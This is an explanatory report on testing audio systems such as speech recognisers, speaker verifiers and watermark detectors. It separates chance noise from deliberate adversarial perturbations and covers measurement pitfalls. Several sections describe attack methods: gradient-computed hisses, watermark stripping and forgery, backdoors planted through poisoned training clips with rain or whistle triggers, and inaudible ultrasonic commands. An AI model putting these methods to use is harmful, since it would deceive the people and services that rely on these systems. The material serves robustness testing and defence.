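# Environmental Corruption and Adversarial Attack on Audio Systems: How They Differ and How to Test for Both

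## Audio systems, perturbations and the measures of damage

A speech recogniser is a program that turns recorded speech into text. Like other audio systems, it makes mistakes when the recording is changed, whether accidentally or deliberately. For example, a dispatcher says "please send the blue van to the north gate today" as a lorry passes, and the recogniser writes "please send the blue fan to the fourth gate of today". Someone then takes a clean recording of the same sentence and adds a faint hiss that a computer has calculated beforehand, and the recogniser writes "please send the blue van to the south gate today".

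The lorry would have made the same noise with no recogniser nearby. Someone chose the hiss, out of all possible faint hisses, for its effect on this recogniser. Shuffling the hiss's samples into random order would leave its power unchanged, but the error would very probably vanish.

A *perturbation* is any change to an audio signal before the system receives it. A *corruption* is a perturbation that arises independently of how the system responds, such as the noise from the lorry. An *adversarial perturbation* is one that someone chooses, by calculation or search, because it makes the system fail.

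Both errors are realistic. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong phrases at random for each, and made DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser of the time, write the chosen phrase in every case. They compare the average difference in loudness between the speech and the added signal to the difference between a person talking and the background of a quiet room. *Degrading Voice* (2025), which covers programs that re-render speech in another person's voice, gives an example of the effect of ordinary noise. After noise in the input, one transcript rendered "the BBC was a disgrace" as "maybe it wasn't a surprise". After an attack, "at home" became "abnormal". Since both noise and attacks can change words in this way, a transcript alone is poor evidence of which one caused an error.

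### What the systems take in and what they put out

Sound reaches all these systems as a waveform, a list of numbers that record the signal's level at equal intervals. At the common rate of 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), 10 seconds of speech is 160,000 numbers. Each is typically a 16-bit integer, which software often rescales to between −1 and 1. Added noise is a second list of the same length, and each of its numbers is added to the corresponding number in the waveform. An attacker with a 10-second clip therefore has 160,000 values to adjust.

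Many systems first convert the waveform to a spectrogram by cutting the sound into short overlapping frames and computing the energy in each frequency band of each frame. *DNSMOS* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2020) uses 20-millisecond frames, starting every 10 milliseconds, and 120 bands, so nine seconds of sound become a 900 by 120 grid. An energy spectrogram drops the phase, which is each wave's position in its cycle, so a program that has to recover the waveform must keep the phase as well.

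| System | Output | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Text | Wrong words |
| Speaker verifier | A score for how closely a voice matches an enrolled one, then accept or reject | An impostor gets in, or the right person does not |
| Deepfake detector | A score for how likely the speech is to be synthetic, then a verdict | Synthetic speech passes as genuine, or the reverse |
| Watermark detector | A probability or a string of hidden bits, then a verdict | A missed mark, or a mark reported where none exists |
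| Audio-language model | Free text in answer to a question or instruction about the sound | A wrong answer, or one that follows words hidden in the audio |

Before producing text, DeepSpeech splits the sound into 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder merges adjacent repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. These probabilities change smoothly with the waveform, even though the final text jumps from one word to another, so an attacker can use their gradients to calculate how to alter the waveform.

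### Signal-to-noise ratio

The usual measure of how strong a perturbation is compares it with the recording it disturbs. If $x$ is the clean waveform and $\delta$ the perturbation, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

where $P$ is the mean of the squared samples and $\|\cdot\|_2$ the square root of their sum. Take speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.1 and noise with a level of 0.001. The speech is 100 times stronger, the logarithm of 100 is 2, and the SNR is 40 dB. At 20 dB the noise has a tenth of the speech's level, and at 0 dB the two are equal. A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation.

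The same formula sets a *perturbation budget*, the limit on the size of the change to the signal. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 114 difficult scenarios for speech recognisers, solves the formula for the size of $\delta$. A ten-second recording of 160,000 samples at level 0.1 has $\|x\|_2 = 0.1 \times \sqrt{160{,}000} = 40$, so a limit of 40 dB allows a perturbation of size up to 0.4, which the attacker can spread evenly or concentrate in bursts.

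The two factors, 10 for power and 20 for amplitude, are easy to confuse. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for watermark detectors, prints a rescaling step that divides the perturbation's amplitude by a factor computed for its power. A perturbation at 10 dB that should be reduced to a 20 dB limit would end up at 30 dB. If the code matches the printed step, the attacks were quieter than their labels indicate.

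SNR is convenient because every added sound has one. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses the same target levels, from 0 to 40 dB, for random noise, the babble of many voices, a single competing talker and a computed attack. The attacks in *TransferBreaker* (2026) range from 17 to 37 dB.

But SNR is a crude measure, and not every figure in decibels is an SNR. Carlini and Wagner report an average distortion of −31 dB, which compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording. If the speech in the ten-second recording above peaks at 0.5, adding a one-sample click of 0.05 gives a distortion of −20 dB by this measure. The SNR from the formula above is 58 dB, because one sample in 160,000 carries almost no power. Anyone comparing results from two papers has to check which quantity each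 one used.

SNR also averages over the whole recording, so a hiss in a pause, where it is easy to hear, counts no more than the same hiss during a shout. Segmental SNR, which averages the ratio frame by frame, follows human hearing more closely, according to *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026). SNR also fails for changes that add no sound. If a recording is delayed by a tenth of a second, the difference from the original has about twice the power of the speech, which gives an SNR of roughly −3 dB even though no listener would notice anything wrong.

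### Word error rate

For recognisers the standard measure of damage is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the output with a correct reference transcript and counts the fewest substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ that turn one into the other. With $N$ words in the reference,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}\times 100\%$$

In the dispatcher's ten-word sentence, the lorry's noise caused two substitutions ("fan" for "van" and "fourth" for "north") and one insertion ("of"), a WER of 30%. The hiss changed one word, a WER of 10%. Only the hiss sends the van to the wrong gate, but the lorry's WER is three times as high because WER counts word errors without regard to meaning. For a *targeted attack*, which seeks a particular wrong output, testers therefore also report the attack success rate. The rule for success can be strict; Carlini and Wagner counted only an exact match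 with the target phrase. For an *untargeted attack*, which accepts any wrong output, WER is good enough.

WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words while $N$ stays fixed. If the speaker says "yes" and the output is "guess who it is", the recogniser has made one substitution and three insertions against a one-word reference, so the WER is 400%. Shah and colleagues measured a WER of 3.2% for Nvidia's Canary recogniser on clean Spanish and about 208% on accented Spanish. Substitutions and deletions together cannot outnumber the words in the reference, so more than half of the errors on accented Spanish must have been insertions.

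That difference of 205 points is the *WER degradation*, the WER on perturbed audio minus the WER on clean audio. The subtraction is necessary because recognisers differ so much in their WER on clean audio. In the same benchmark, WER on clean English ranged from 4.0% for one small version of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, to 26.5% for DeepSpeech, so a raw score on noisy speech would attribute to the noise errors that DeepSpeech makes without it. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio input of models that also process video and text, reports both the absolute WER and the change, which is better practice.

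WER also depends on how a tester combines recordings. Shah and colleagues remove punctuation, convert the text to lowercase, and then divide the total errors in the set by the total number of reference words. Averaging the WER of each file instead can let short clips dominate the result. For example, a one-word clip with a WER of 400% and a 99-word clip with no errors give 4% by the first method and 200% by the second.

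Audio-language models need a different measure because a good answer can be worded in many ways. *SoundBreak* uses a second language model to judge each answer against reference information. It counts an attack as successful when the judge marks the answer to the clean input correct and the answer to the attacked input incorrect. Any mistakes by the judge therefore directly affect the result.

### Error rates of detectors

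A detector answers yes or no, so it can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of positive cases that it labels negative. A watermark detector, for example, checks recordings for a hidden signal that a speech generator embeds to mark its output as machine-made. If the detector misses 30 of 1,000 marked recordings and flags 5 of 1,000 unmarked ones, its false negative rate is 3% and its false positive rate is 0.5%.

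Raising a detector's threshold lowers its false positive rate but raises its false negative rate. Liu and colleagues tested detectors that read 16 bits from a recording and report a watermark when enough of them match the embedded string. Timbre's threshold was 0.8125, or 13 of 16 bits. Random bits would match 13 or more about 1% of the time. A threshold of 14 bits would reduce that chance to about 0.2%, but the detector would then miss watermarks in which a perturbation had flipped three bits. For each detector, Liu and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept both rates below 1% on unperturbed audio. Results under attack mean little without such a baseline, because a detector that flags every recording has a false negative rate of zero.

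An attacker may want to raise the false positive rate or the false negative rate, depending on the system. Stripping a watermark or passing synthetic speech off as real causes a false negative. Forging a watermark causes a false positive, as does getting past a speaker verifier if "positive" means that the voice matches. Conventions vary, so a test report should state which class is positive.

### Quality scores

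Loud enough noise will make any speech recogniser fail, so an error rate is informative only alongside a measure of how the perturbation changed the sound for a human listener. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) measures attack success and the audibility of the perturbation separately.

SNR alone can't measure how audible a perturbation is, because audibility also depends on where the energy falls. A loud sound hides a fainter one close to it in frequency, an effect called auditory masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking to hide their perturbations and checked with human listeners that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Every attack still produced its full target sentence.

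Such listening tests are the best evidence, but they are slow and expensive. The common substitutes estimate a mean opinion score, the average rating listeners would give on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

PESQ compares the perturbed recording with a clean reference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) specified it in *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), a standard for narrow-band telephone networks and speech codecs. The ITU deleted the standard as out of date on 5 January 2024 and refers users to its successor, P.863, but researchers still use PESQ.

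ViSQOL also needs a clean reference. *ViSQOL v3* (Chinen, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that makes a spectrogram of each recording, aligns patches of about half a second, computes their similarity and maps it to a score. Liu and colleagues prefer ViSQOL to SNR and treat a score of 3 or more as generally good quality. That threshold looks low. When a Google team ran ViSQOL on video calls, calls on good networks scored 4.21 to 4.28, and those on extremely bad networks, where the developers expected audible damage, still scored 3.72 to 3.94. The Google team and Liu's group used different material, so the comparison is rough, but a perturbation that scores 3 may be quite easy to hear.

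DNSMOS is a neural network that rates audio quality without a reference recording. Reddy and colleagues trained it on about 120,000 human-rated clips, most of them output from noise-suppression software. When scores were averaged over all the clips from each noise suppressor, DNSMOS correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.93 and PESQ at 0.78. On single clips, even two rounds of human ratings correlated at only about 0.5, so one DNSMOS score for one attacked recording is weak evidence. A later version, *DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021), scores the speech, the background noise and the overall quality separately.

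Damage estimates can differ greatly depending on whether a measure compares the audio with a reference recording. Shah and colleagues put the estimates from PESQ, which uses a reference, and DNSMOS, which does not, on a common scale where 50 is average and higher is worse. Speech slowed to seven-eighths of its speed scored 85.7 with PESQ and 17.6 with DNSMOS. Presumably PESQ penalises every departure from the original, while DNSMOS has no original to compare with and so rates the slowed speech as clean. Neither measure was designed for adversarial perturbations, so some human listening is hard to avoid when testing whether an attack is inaudible.

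### Access, and two habits of testing

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and gradients (which measure how its output responds to small changes in input). A *black-box* attacker knows nothing about the internals and works by observing outputs or attacking a substitute model. A *no-box* perturbation, such as ordinary MP3 compression, requires no access to the system or its outputs.

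Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that speech researchers concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind, because these are always present and nobody had solved them. Test sets of noisy speech go back to at least 2000. Image researchers came to focus on the worst case instead, so much that "robustness" alone often meant robustness to attack. As late as 2018, Carlini and Wagner wrote that there had been comparatively little work on attacks in audio.

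A recogniser could gain a reputation for robustness from tests of environmental corruption without being tested against adversarial attack, as Whisper did. Whisper copes well with random noise and unfamiliar recordings, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports white-box attacks that fooled Whisper models of every size on a large majority of inputs. Whisper was no more robust to untargeted attacks than previously tested recognisers.

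## Classifying a perturbation by method, objective and scope

Whisper can cope well with random noise and badly with attacks because the two kinds of test measure different quantities. Hendrycks and Dietterich define both for a classifier $f$ that should return the label $y$ for the input $x$, where the pairs $(x,y)$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. *Corruption robustness* is the expected accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions:

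$$R_{\text{corruption}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Each $c$ is one corruption, such as street noise at a certain level, and its weight in the average should approximate how often it occurs in the world. *Adversarial robustness* is the accuracy that remains under the worst perturbation $\delta$ within a budget $b$:

$$R_{\text{universal}}=\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

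The subscript $p$ determines the measure of size. With $p=2$, size is the square root of the sum of squared samples, as in the SNR formula. With $p=\infty$, it is the largest absolute sample value. The minimum does not depend on how likely a perturbation is to occur by chance, so a hiss that chance would almost never produce still counts in full if it is quiet enough.

### One perturbation for all recordings, or one for each

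The position of the minimum decides what kind of attacker the formula describes. Hendrycks and Dietterich put it outside the probability, so the attacker has to choose one $\delta$ in advance and add it to every recording. That is a *universal perturbation*. Carlini and Wagner instead computed a new perturbation for each recording, and for such *utterance-specific* attacks the minimum belongs inside:

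$$R_{\text{specific}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{specific}}$ cannot exceed $R_{\text{universal}}$, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each recording can also choose the universal one every time.

The same system can have different accuracies under the same set of perturbations, depending on how the perturbation is chosen. Suppose a test set has four recordings and the budget allows four perturbations. Perturbation A makes the system fail on recordings 1 and 2, B on recording 3, C on recording 4, and D on none. If one perturbation is picked at random with equal odds, the possible accuracies are 50%, 75%, 75% and 100%, an average of 75%. An attacker who must use one perturbation for every recording picks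 A, which reduces accuracy to 50%. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each recording reduces it to 0%.

For a speech recogniser, the attack maximises error instead of minimising accuracy. Speech Robust Bench (Shah et al.) includes both forms of attack. Its utterance-specific attack seeks the $\delta$ that maximises the loss on one recording, where the loss is a smooth measure of the distance between the output and the true transcript. Its universal attack fits $\delta$ to a development set until the character error rate there passes a threshold, then adds it to separate test recordings. Separate recordings are needed because a perturbation that works only on the recordings it was fitted to isn't universal. Both attacks use SNR limits between 10 and 40 dB. The printed constraint for the utterance-specific attack, $\mathrm{SNR}\le\epsilon$, looks reversed, because a ceiling on SNR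 would allow a perturbation of any loudness. Limiting the loudness requires $\mathrm{SNR}\ge\epsilon$.

The average is also easier to estimate than the minimum. A thousand random draws are enough to estimate average accuracy to within about three percentage points, but no number of random draws can do the same for a minimum over 160,000 sample values. A successful attack proves an upper limit on robust accuracy, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded.

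An average has its own weakness because it depends on which corruptions someone chooses to include in $C$. For images, Hendrycks and Dietterich used 15 types of corruption at five severities, 75 in all. A system that failed completely on one of the 75 and never on the others would still average 98.7%. If that one corruption were train noise in an audio test, the high average would hide a serious problem for a call centre beside a railway.

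Hendrycks and Dietterich also define *perturbation robustness*, the probability that the output on the perturbed input equals the output on the original. They use "perturbation" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a small change chosen without regard to the classifier. The measure needs no correct transcript, so it suits untranscribed field recordings. But a recogniser that outputs the same wrong sentence every time gets a perfect score.

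### Three axes

The formulas don't describe what an attacker knows or wants. A tester can record this missing information on three axes: how the perturbation came about (method), what it is for (objective), and how far it reaches (scope).

| Axis | Corruption | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Chance, a random draw, or the equipment and surroundings | Search, guided by the system's outputs or by a substitute model | Calculation from the model's gradients |
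| Objective | None | Any error, a chosen output, evasion, forgery or denial of service | The same |
| Scope: recordings | Usually many | One or many | One or many |
| Scope: extent | Whole signal (hum) or a segment (a slammed door) | Whole signal or a segment | Whole signal or a segment |
| Scope: representation | Waveform | Waveform or features | Waveform or features |
| Scope: channel | Digital or physical | Digital or physical | Digital or physical |

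The scope rows are nearly the same in every column, so scope helps describe a perturbation but does not determine its class. For example, a short burst played through a loudspeaker could belong to any of the three classes.

For a detector, *evasion* here means getting something past it, and *forgery* means making it report something that is not there. Liu and colleagues formulate watermark removal, a form of evasion, as finding a $\delta$ that, when added to the marked recording $s_w$, makes the detector return 0 while a quality score $Q(s_w+\delta)$ stays close to $Q(s_w)$. Forgery has the same form, but starts from an unmarked recording and requires a detector output of 1. A forger could use a false watermark to have a genuine recording dismissed as machine-made.

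*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "evasion" more broadly, to cover any change to an input after deployment that alters the model's prediction, including forgery. The meaning of "denial of service" also varies. Shah and colleagues use it for a universal perturbation, inserted somewhere in the transcription pipeline, that spoils every transcript. Vassilev and colleagues would class that as a violation of integrity, because the service still returns transcripts, but they are wrong. They reserve "availability" for interference with timely and reliable access, for example through inputs that make a model consume excessive time or energy.

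An attack can alter the waveform or features computed from it, such as the spectrogram, but a fair test counts success on the final waveform in both cases. Liu and colleagues ran one black-box attack on both the waveform and the spectrogram, and another on the spectrogram alone because it was built for images. An attacker must convert an edited spectrogram back to sound before sending it. The spectrogram's overlapping frames share samples, so arbitrary edits can contradict each other, and the reconstructed waveform then has a slightly different spectrogram from the one the attacker designed.

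The table treats the attacker's knowledge as part of method, but knowledge also comes in degrees. Vassilev and colleagues place a *grey-box* attacker, who may know the architecture but not the parameters, between the white-box and black-box attackers. In the watermark tests of Liu and colleagues, the white-box attacker has both the decoder's parameters and the string of bits hidden in the recording. Someone who has downloaded an open detector but does not know the string has less information, so the label "white-box" alone does not tell readers enough about what the attacker knows.

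### How published schemes differ

Speech Robust Bench sorts its scenarios into clean speech, social gatherings, speech variations, environmental effects, digital augmentations and adversarial attacks. It defines the first five groups by the source of the difficulty and the last by how someone produced it. Digital augmentations include low-pass and high-pass filters, pitch shifts, tempo changes and white noise. Not every group contains perturbations. Social gatherings are real recordings of dinner parties and meetings, and speech variations include accents. An accent is a natural variation, because no unaccented original was altered to produce it.

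Benchmarks for watermark detectors sort perturbations by access instead. Liu and colleagues use twelve no-box perturbations, two black-box attacks and one white-box attack. They describe the no-box group as changes made "blindly or even unintentionally", so it includes compression whether a platform applies it routinely or a forger applies it hoping to defeat the detector. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same three groups but define them by the attacker's access, and they report the no-box results under "No-box attacks". Their seventeen no-box perturbations include factory noise, babble and the sound of a Volvo, and they acknowledge that such processing is common in ordinary transmission. Calling these perturbations attacks doesn't affect the measurements, but it could mislead someone who reads in a summary that a detector "failed under attack".

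Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, distinguish four kinds of robustness:

- environmental, against noise, reverberation, channel distortion, accent and speaking rate;
- interactional, against changes in the wording of a prompt or the order of answers;
- temporal, over long recordings and many turns of conversation;
- adversarial, against deliberate perturbations, malicious inputs and manipulation during training.

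Older benchmarks for recognisers do not test interactional or temporal robustness, since recognisers take no instructions and usually process one utterance at a time. Luo and colleagues also separate robustness from safety, which is whether a model follows its behavioural policies. An altered waveform that makes a model obey a harmful request therefore belongs under both safety and adversarial robustness, so two teams could classify the same experiment differently.

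The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes failures outside adversarial use, including environmental corruption, so a test plan based only on this taxonomy will include no noise tests.

A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, shows how much the schemes differ. The table uses each scheme's definitions to classify two identical filters, one in a telephone line and one that an attacker chose because a system fails on it.

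| Scheme | Basis of the groups | Filter in a telephone line | Same filter, picked by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Mostly the source of the difficulty | Digital augmentation | Digital augmentation |
| Liu and colleagues | Access to the system | No-box | Black-box if the attacker used the detector's outputs, otherwise no-box |
| Sedaghati and colleagues | Access to the system | No-box attack | Black-box or no-box attack |
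| Luo and colleagues | Source and intent | Environmental | Adversarial |
| Vassilev and colleagues | The attacker | Out of scope | Evasion |

### Why the operation does not settle the class

Noise, filtering and compression can't be ruled out as attacks by method alone, because attackers don't rely only on gradient methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising anything. The audio equivalents would be trimming, muting and filtering, which an ordinary editing program can do. Luo and colleagues likewise warn that attackers can use natural environmental noise to steer an audio-language model.

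A perturbation is an attack rather than environmental corruption if someone picked it over others because of its effect on the system. Selection can raise the success rate even if every candidate is ordinary. Suppose each of 20 common compression settings strips a watermark from 5% of recordings. A platform that always uses one setting removes 5% of the watermarks. A forger who tries all 20 on each recording and keeps any version that works succeeds on $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of recordings if the settings' effects are independent. In practice the settings would probably tend to strip the watermark from the same recordings, so the real figure would be lower, but it can't fall below 5%. Search programs can automate this over many kinds of ordinary transformation.

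Testers can introduce selection by accident. Someone who tests 1,000 random noises and reports only the most damaging one has carried out a crude black-box attack and should label the result accordingly.

### Questions for classifying a case

These questions are in order because an early answer can change the meaning of a later one.

1. Did anything change the signal before the system received it? If not, the cause may be an accent, a long recording or a reworded prompt, and the case is not a perturbation.
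2. Could anyone have tampered with the training data or the model? If so, an ordinary sound may be a trigger.
3. Did anyone select this perturbation for its effect on this system or a similar one? If not, it is a corruption, whatever the person's motive.
4. What guided the selection? Gradients make the attack white-box, and outputs or a substitute model make it black-box. An attacker who relied only on general or published knowledge made a no-box attack.
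5. What result did the attacker want?
6. Does the perturbation work on one recording or many, on the whole signal or a segment, on the waveform or on features, and in a file or through the air?

An investigator with only the failed recording often can't answer question 3. If the clean original is available, the investigator can add fresh noise to it, matching the level and spectrum of the noise in the failed recording. If the error persists through most replacements, the system is weak against that kind of noise in general, and nobody needed to select a particular noise to cause the error. If the error disappears, something particular about the original noise caused it. This is typical of a calculated perturbation, but an unlucky natural noise would give the same result, so the check measures how rare the failure is without showing who caused it.

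### Hard cases

A platform that compresses every upload to MP3 produces a corruption, because it would use the same settings if watermarks did not exist. When a forger compresses a file to MP3, the classification depends on how the forger chose the compression. Trying settings against the detector is a black-box attack. Picking a codec from published results, without ever running the detector, is a no-box attack, because someone else did the selecting. A forger who compresses the file on a hunch has a hostile motive but has not used any results to select the compression, so the ordinary corruption test already predicts the chance of success. Motive affects how often such files turn up, but not what a given MP3 setting does to a given file.

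An optimised linear filter is harder, because it looks like everyday equipment and an attacker can still compute it from gradients. A filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of recent ones:

$$y[n]=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}h[k]\,x[n-k],\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h[k]}=\sum_n\frac{\partial L}{\partial y[n]}\,x[n-k]$$

The second equation gives the effect of each weight $h[k]$ on the loss $L$, so an attacker with white-box access can adjust the weights step by step. With $K=64$, the attacker chooses 64 numbers, compared with 160,000 for noise added to a ten-second recording. The result is an adversarial perturbation, even though it is also an ordinary equaliser setting. If a cheap loudspeaker happened to have the same weights, it would produce exactly the same output samples, but the change to the audio would be a corruption.

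The filter does not fit the formal definitions neatly either. The attack is universal because it uses the same weights for every recording, but the difference $\delta=y-x$ changes with each recording. A natural fix is to take the minimum over filters, $\min_{h\in H}\mathbb{P}(f(h*x)=y)$, where $H$ is the set of permitted filters and $*$ denotes filtering. SNR is a poor way to limit $H$ because it would rule out even a harmless delay, which is also a filter. Limiting how much the filter can raise or lower each frequency band, say to 3 dB, would better match what a listener notices, but echo would need a separate limit.

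Question 2 is included because of *backdoors*, hidden rules that an attacker plants in a model during training and that a trigger later activates. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) mixed everyday sounds (rain, a whistle or a bird call) into a small share of the training clips as triggers and gave those clips a label of the attacker's choice. One task was to recognise ten spoken keywords in one-second clips. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a convolutional network classified 99.2% of clips with rain, 99.9% with the whistle and 99.4% with the bird call as the attacker's word. The network with the rain backdoor was 92.2% accurate on clean clips, compared with 92.8% for a network with no backdoor, so a test on clean speech would have shown almost no difference.

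The attack still worked when Xin and colleagues weakened it. Its success rate passed 90% when they poisoned only 2% of the training data, and also when the trigger lasted only a tenth of a second. When they left every label correct, the attack needed more poisoned clips, but about 1,000, or 5%, were enough for a success rate above 90% on the convolutional network. In another test, they recorded voices with summer cicadas in the background and report that the backdoor still worked.

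A failure triggered by rain is an attack if someone chose that sound and altered the training data so that the model would respond to it, even though the failure alone would look like a corruption. Natural triggers also fit poorly into the NIST taxonomy, in which backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the test data, because rain can supply the trigger at test time without the attacker. Xin and colleagues call their attacker "grey box", which is awkward because the term describes knowledge. This attacker knows nothing about the model but can alter a few training clips, which is a capability. A threat model should list knowledge and capability separately, as NIST does.

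These experiments used small classifiers, one of them trained to tell foods apart by the sound of eating, so the percentages may not apply to a full speech recogniser. The results table also omits how often a clean model outputs the attacker's word in the same rain, a control that a tester can easily add. Rain alone should spread errors over many words, while a backdoor should push them towards the attacker's word. WER alone would not show this difference, so a noise test should also keep the transcripts.

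Ultrasonic commands raise a different problem, which is where the system begins. An attacker can shift a spoken command $m(t)$ to frequencies above human hearing by using it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, $s(t)=(1+m(t))\cos\omega t$. A microphone is slightly nonlinear, so its output contains a small amount of $s(t)^2$. The low-frequency part of that square is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+m(t)+\tfrac{1}{2}m(t)^2$$

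and includes the original command. The microphone's circuits filter out the ultrasound and keep the speech. People in the room hear nothing, while the recording contains an audible, if distorted, voice.

If the recogniser transcribes that voice correctly, the failure is in the microphone, and the recogniser's WER on the recording could be zero. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists sensor attacks such as spoofing and jamming separately from adversarial attacks on perception. An ultrasonic command fits well among the sensor attacks. If the system under test is the whole device, the command is an adversarial perturbation with a chosen output, sent physically and without any access to the model. Stray ultrasound from a machine could add noise to a recording by the same route, but that would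 be a corruption.

A tester can't reproduce an ultrasonic command by adding ultrasound to a file sampled at 16 kHz, because such a file can't hold frequencies above 8 kHz. Testing a real ultrasonic command has to include the microphone. Xin and colleagues encountered the 8 kHz limit with a backdoor triggered by a 21 kHz tone, which succeeded in 99.8% of cases on the eating sounds but in only 14.6% and 2.5% on the two keyword models. They attribute the low rates to the keyword recordings being sampled at 16 kHz. Their description of the data gives that sampling rate for the eating sounds and 44.1 kHz for the keywords, but the results make sense only if the description has swapped the two.

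### The same line in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It names adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned model components. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, so an assessor should take the application date from the amended Act, not an older guide.

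Noise from a passing lorry falls under paragraph 4 and an optimised filter under paragraph 5. The rain backdoor also falls under paragraph 5, because poisoned data created the vulnerability. Paragraph 5 does not match the selection test exactly, because it also depends on who is acting. A customer with a valid account who queries a watermark detector until a forged recording passes has selected a perturbation, but it is less clear from the wording whether that customer is an "unauthorised third party".

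Legal writers do not agree on what "robustness" means. The Act uses "robustness" for the duty in paragraph 4 of Article 15 and "cybersecurity" for the one in paragraph 5, and *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also lists them as separate duties. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), when discussing Article 15, uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. A supplier's statement that a speech recogniser is "robust under Article 15" could therefore be based on noise tests, attack tests or both.

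The difference affects which remedy works. Paragraph 4 suggests technical redundancy, such as a backup system. If two recognisers each fail on 5% of noisy recordings, independently of each other, both fail on only 0.25%. An attacker can remove that independence. Vassilev and colleagues note that, in work on images, universal perturbations often carry over from one network architecture to another. A backup that protects well against traffic noise may therefore fail on the same adversarial recording as the main system.

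## Testing against noise, filtering and distortion

Testers usually start from a simple equation for how speech reaches an audio system. If $x$ is the clean speech and $y$ the signal that the system receives,

$$y = h * x + n$$

Here $n$ is noise, $*$ denotes filtering, and $h$ is the *impulse response*, which is what a microphone in the same place would record if someone made a single sharp click. In a room, $h$ is the click followed by its reflections from the walls. Each sample of speech produces its own copy of this pattern, and the copies add up. For a telephone line, $h$ is much shorter and mainly makes some frequencies stronger and others weaker.

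A tester can use this equation to produce thousands of test recordings from clean speech, a few impulse responses and a few noise files, and the original transcripts stay correct. The equation covers noise, filters and reverberation, but clipping, codecs, lost packets and speed changes need separate steps.

### Noise, filters and rooms

Noise covers a speech sound when it has more energy than the sound in the same frequency band at the same moment, so its effect depends on its spectrum as well as its level. White noise has equal power at all frequencies. In a recording sampled at 16 kHz, half of that power lies above 4 kHz, where vowels have little energy but an "s" has a lot. Engine noise has most of its power at low frequencies, so it leaves most consonants audible. Babble has roughly the same spectrum as speech, and a recogniser may also transcribe words from it.

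The severity parameter for noise is the SNR. To reach a chosen SNR, a tester multiplies the noise by

$$g=\frac{R_x}{R_n}\,10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_n$ are the root-mean-square levels of the speech and the noise. Suppose the speech has a level of 0.1, the recorded noise has a level of 0.05, and the target is 10 dB. Then $g = 2 \times 0.316 = 0.632$, and the scaled noise has a level of 0.0316. Since the factors 10 and 20 are easy to confuse, the test program should recompute the SNR of each finished mixture.

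Pauses can also make the added noise quieter than intended. If half of a recording is silent, its level over the whole file is 3 dB lower than its level while the person is talking, so noise at a nominal 10 dB is 13 dB below the speech. Measuring $R_x$ only where someone is talking avoids this. If the mixture exceeds the range from −1 to 1, the tester should turn the whole mixture down, because cutting off the peaks would add a second corruption.

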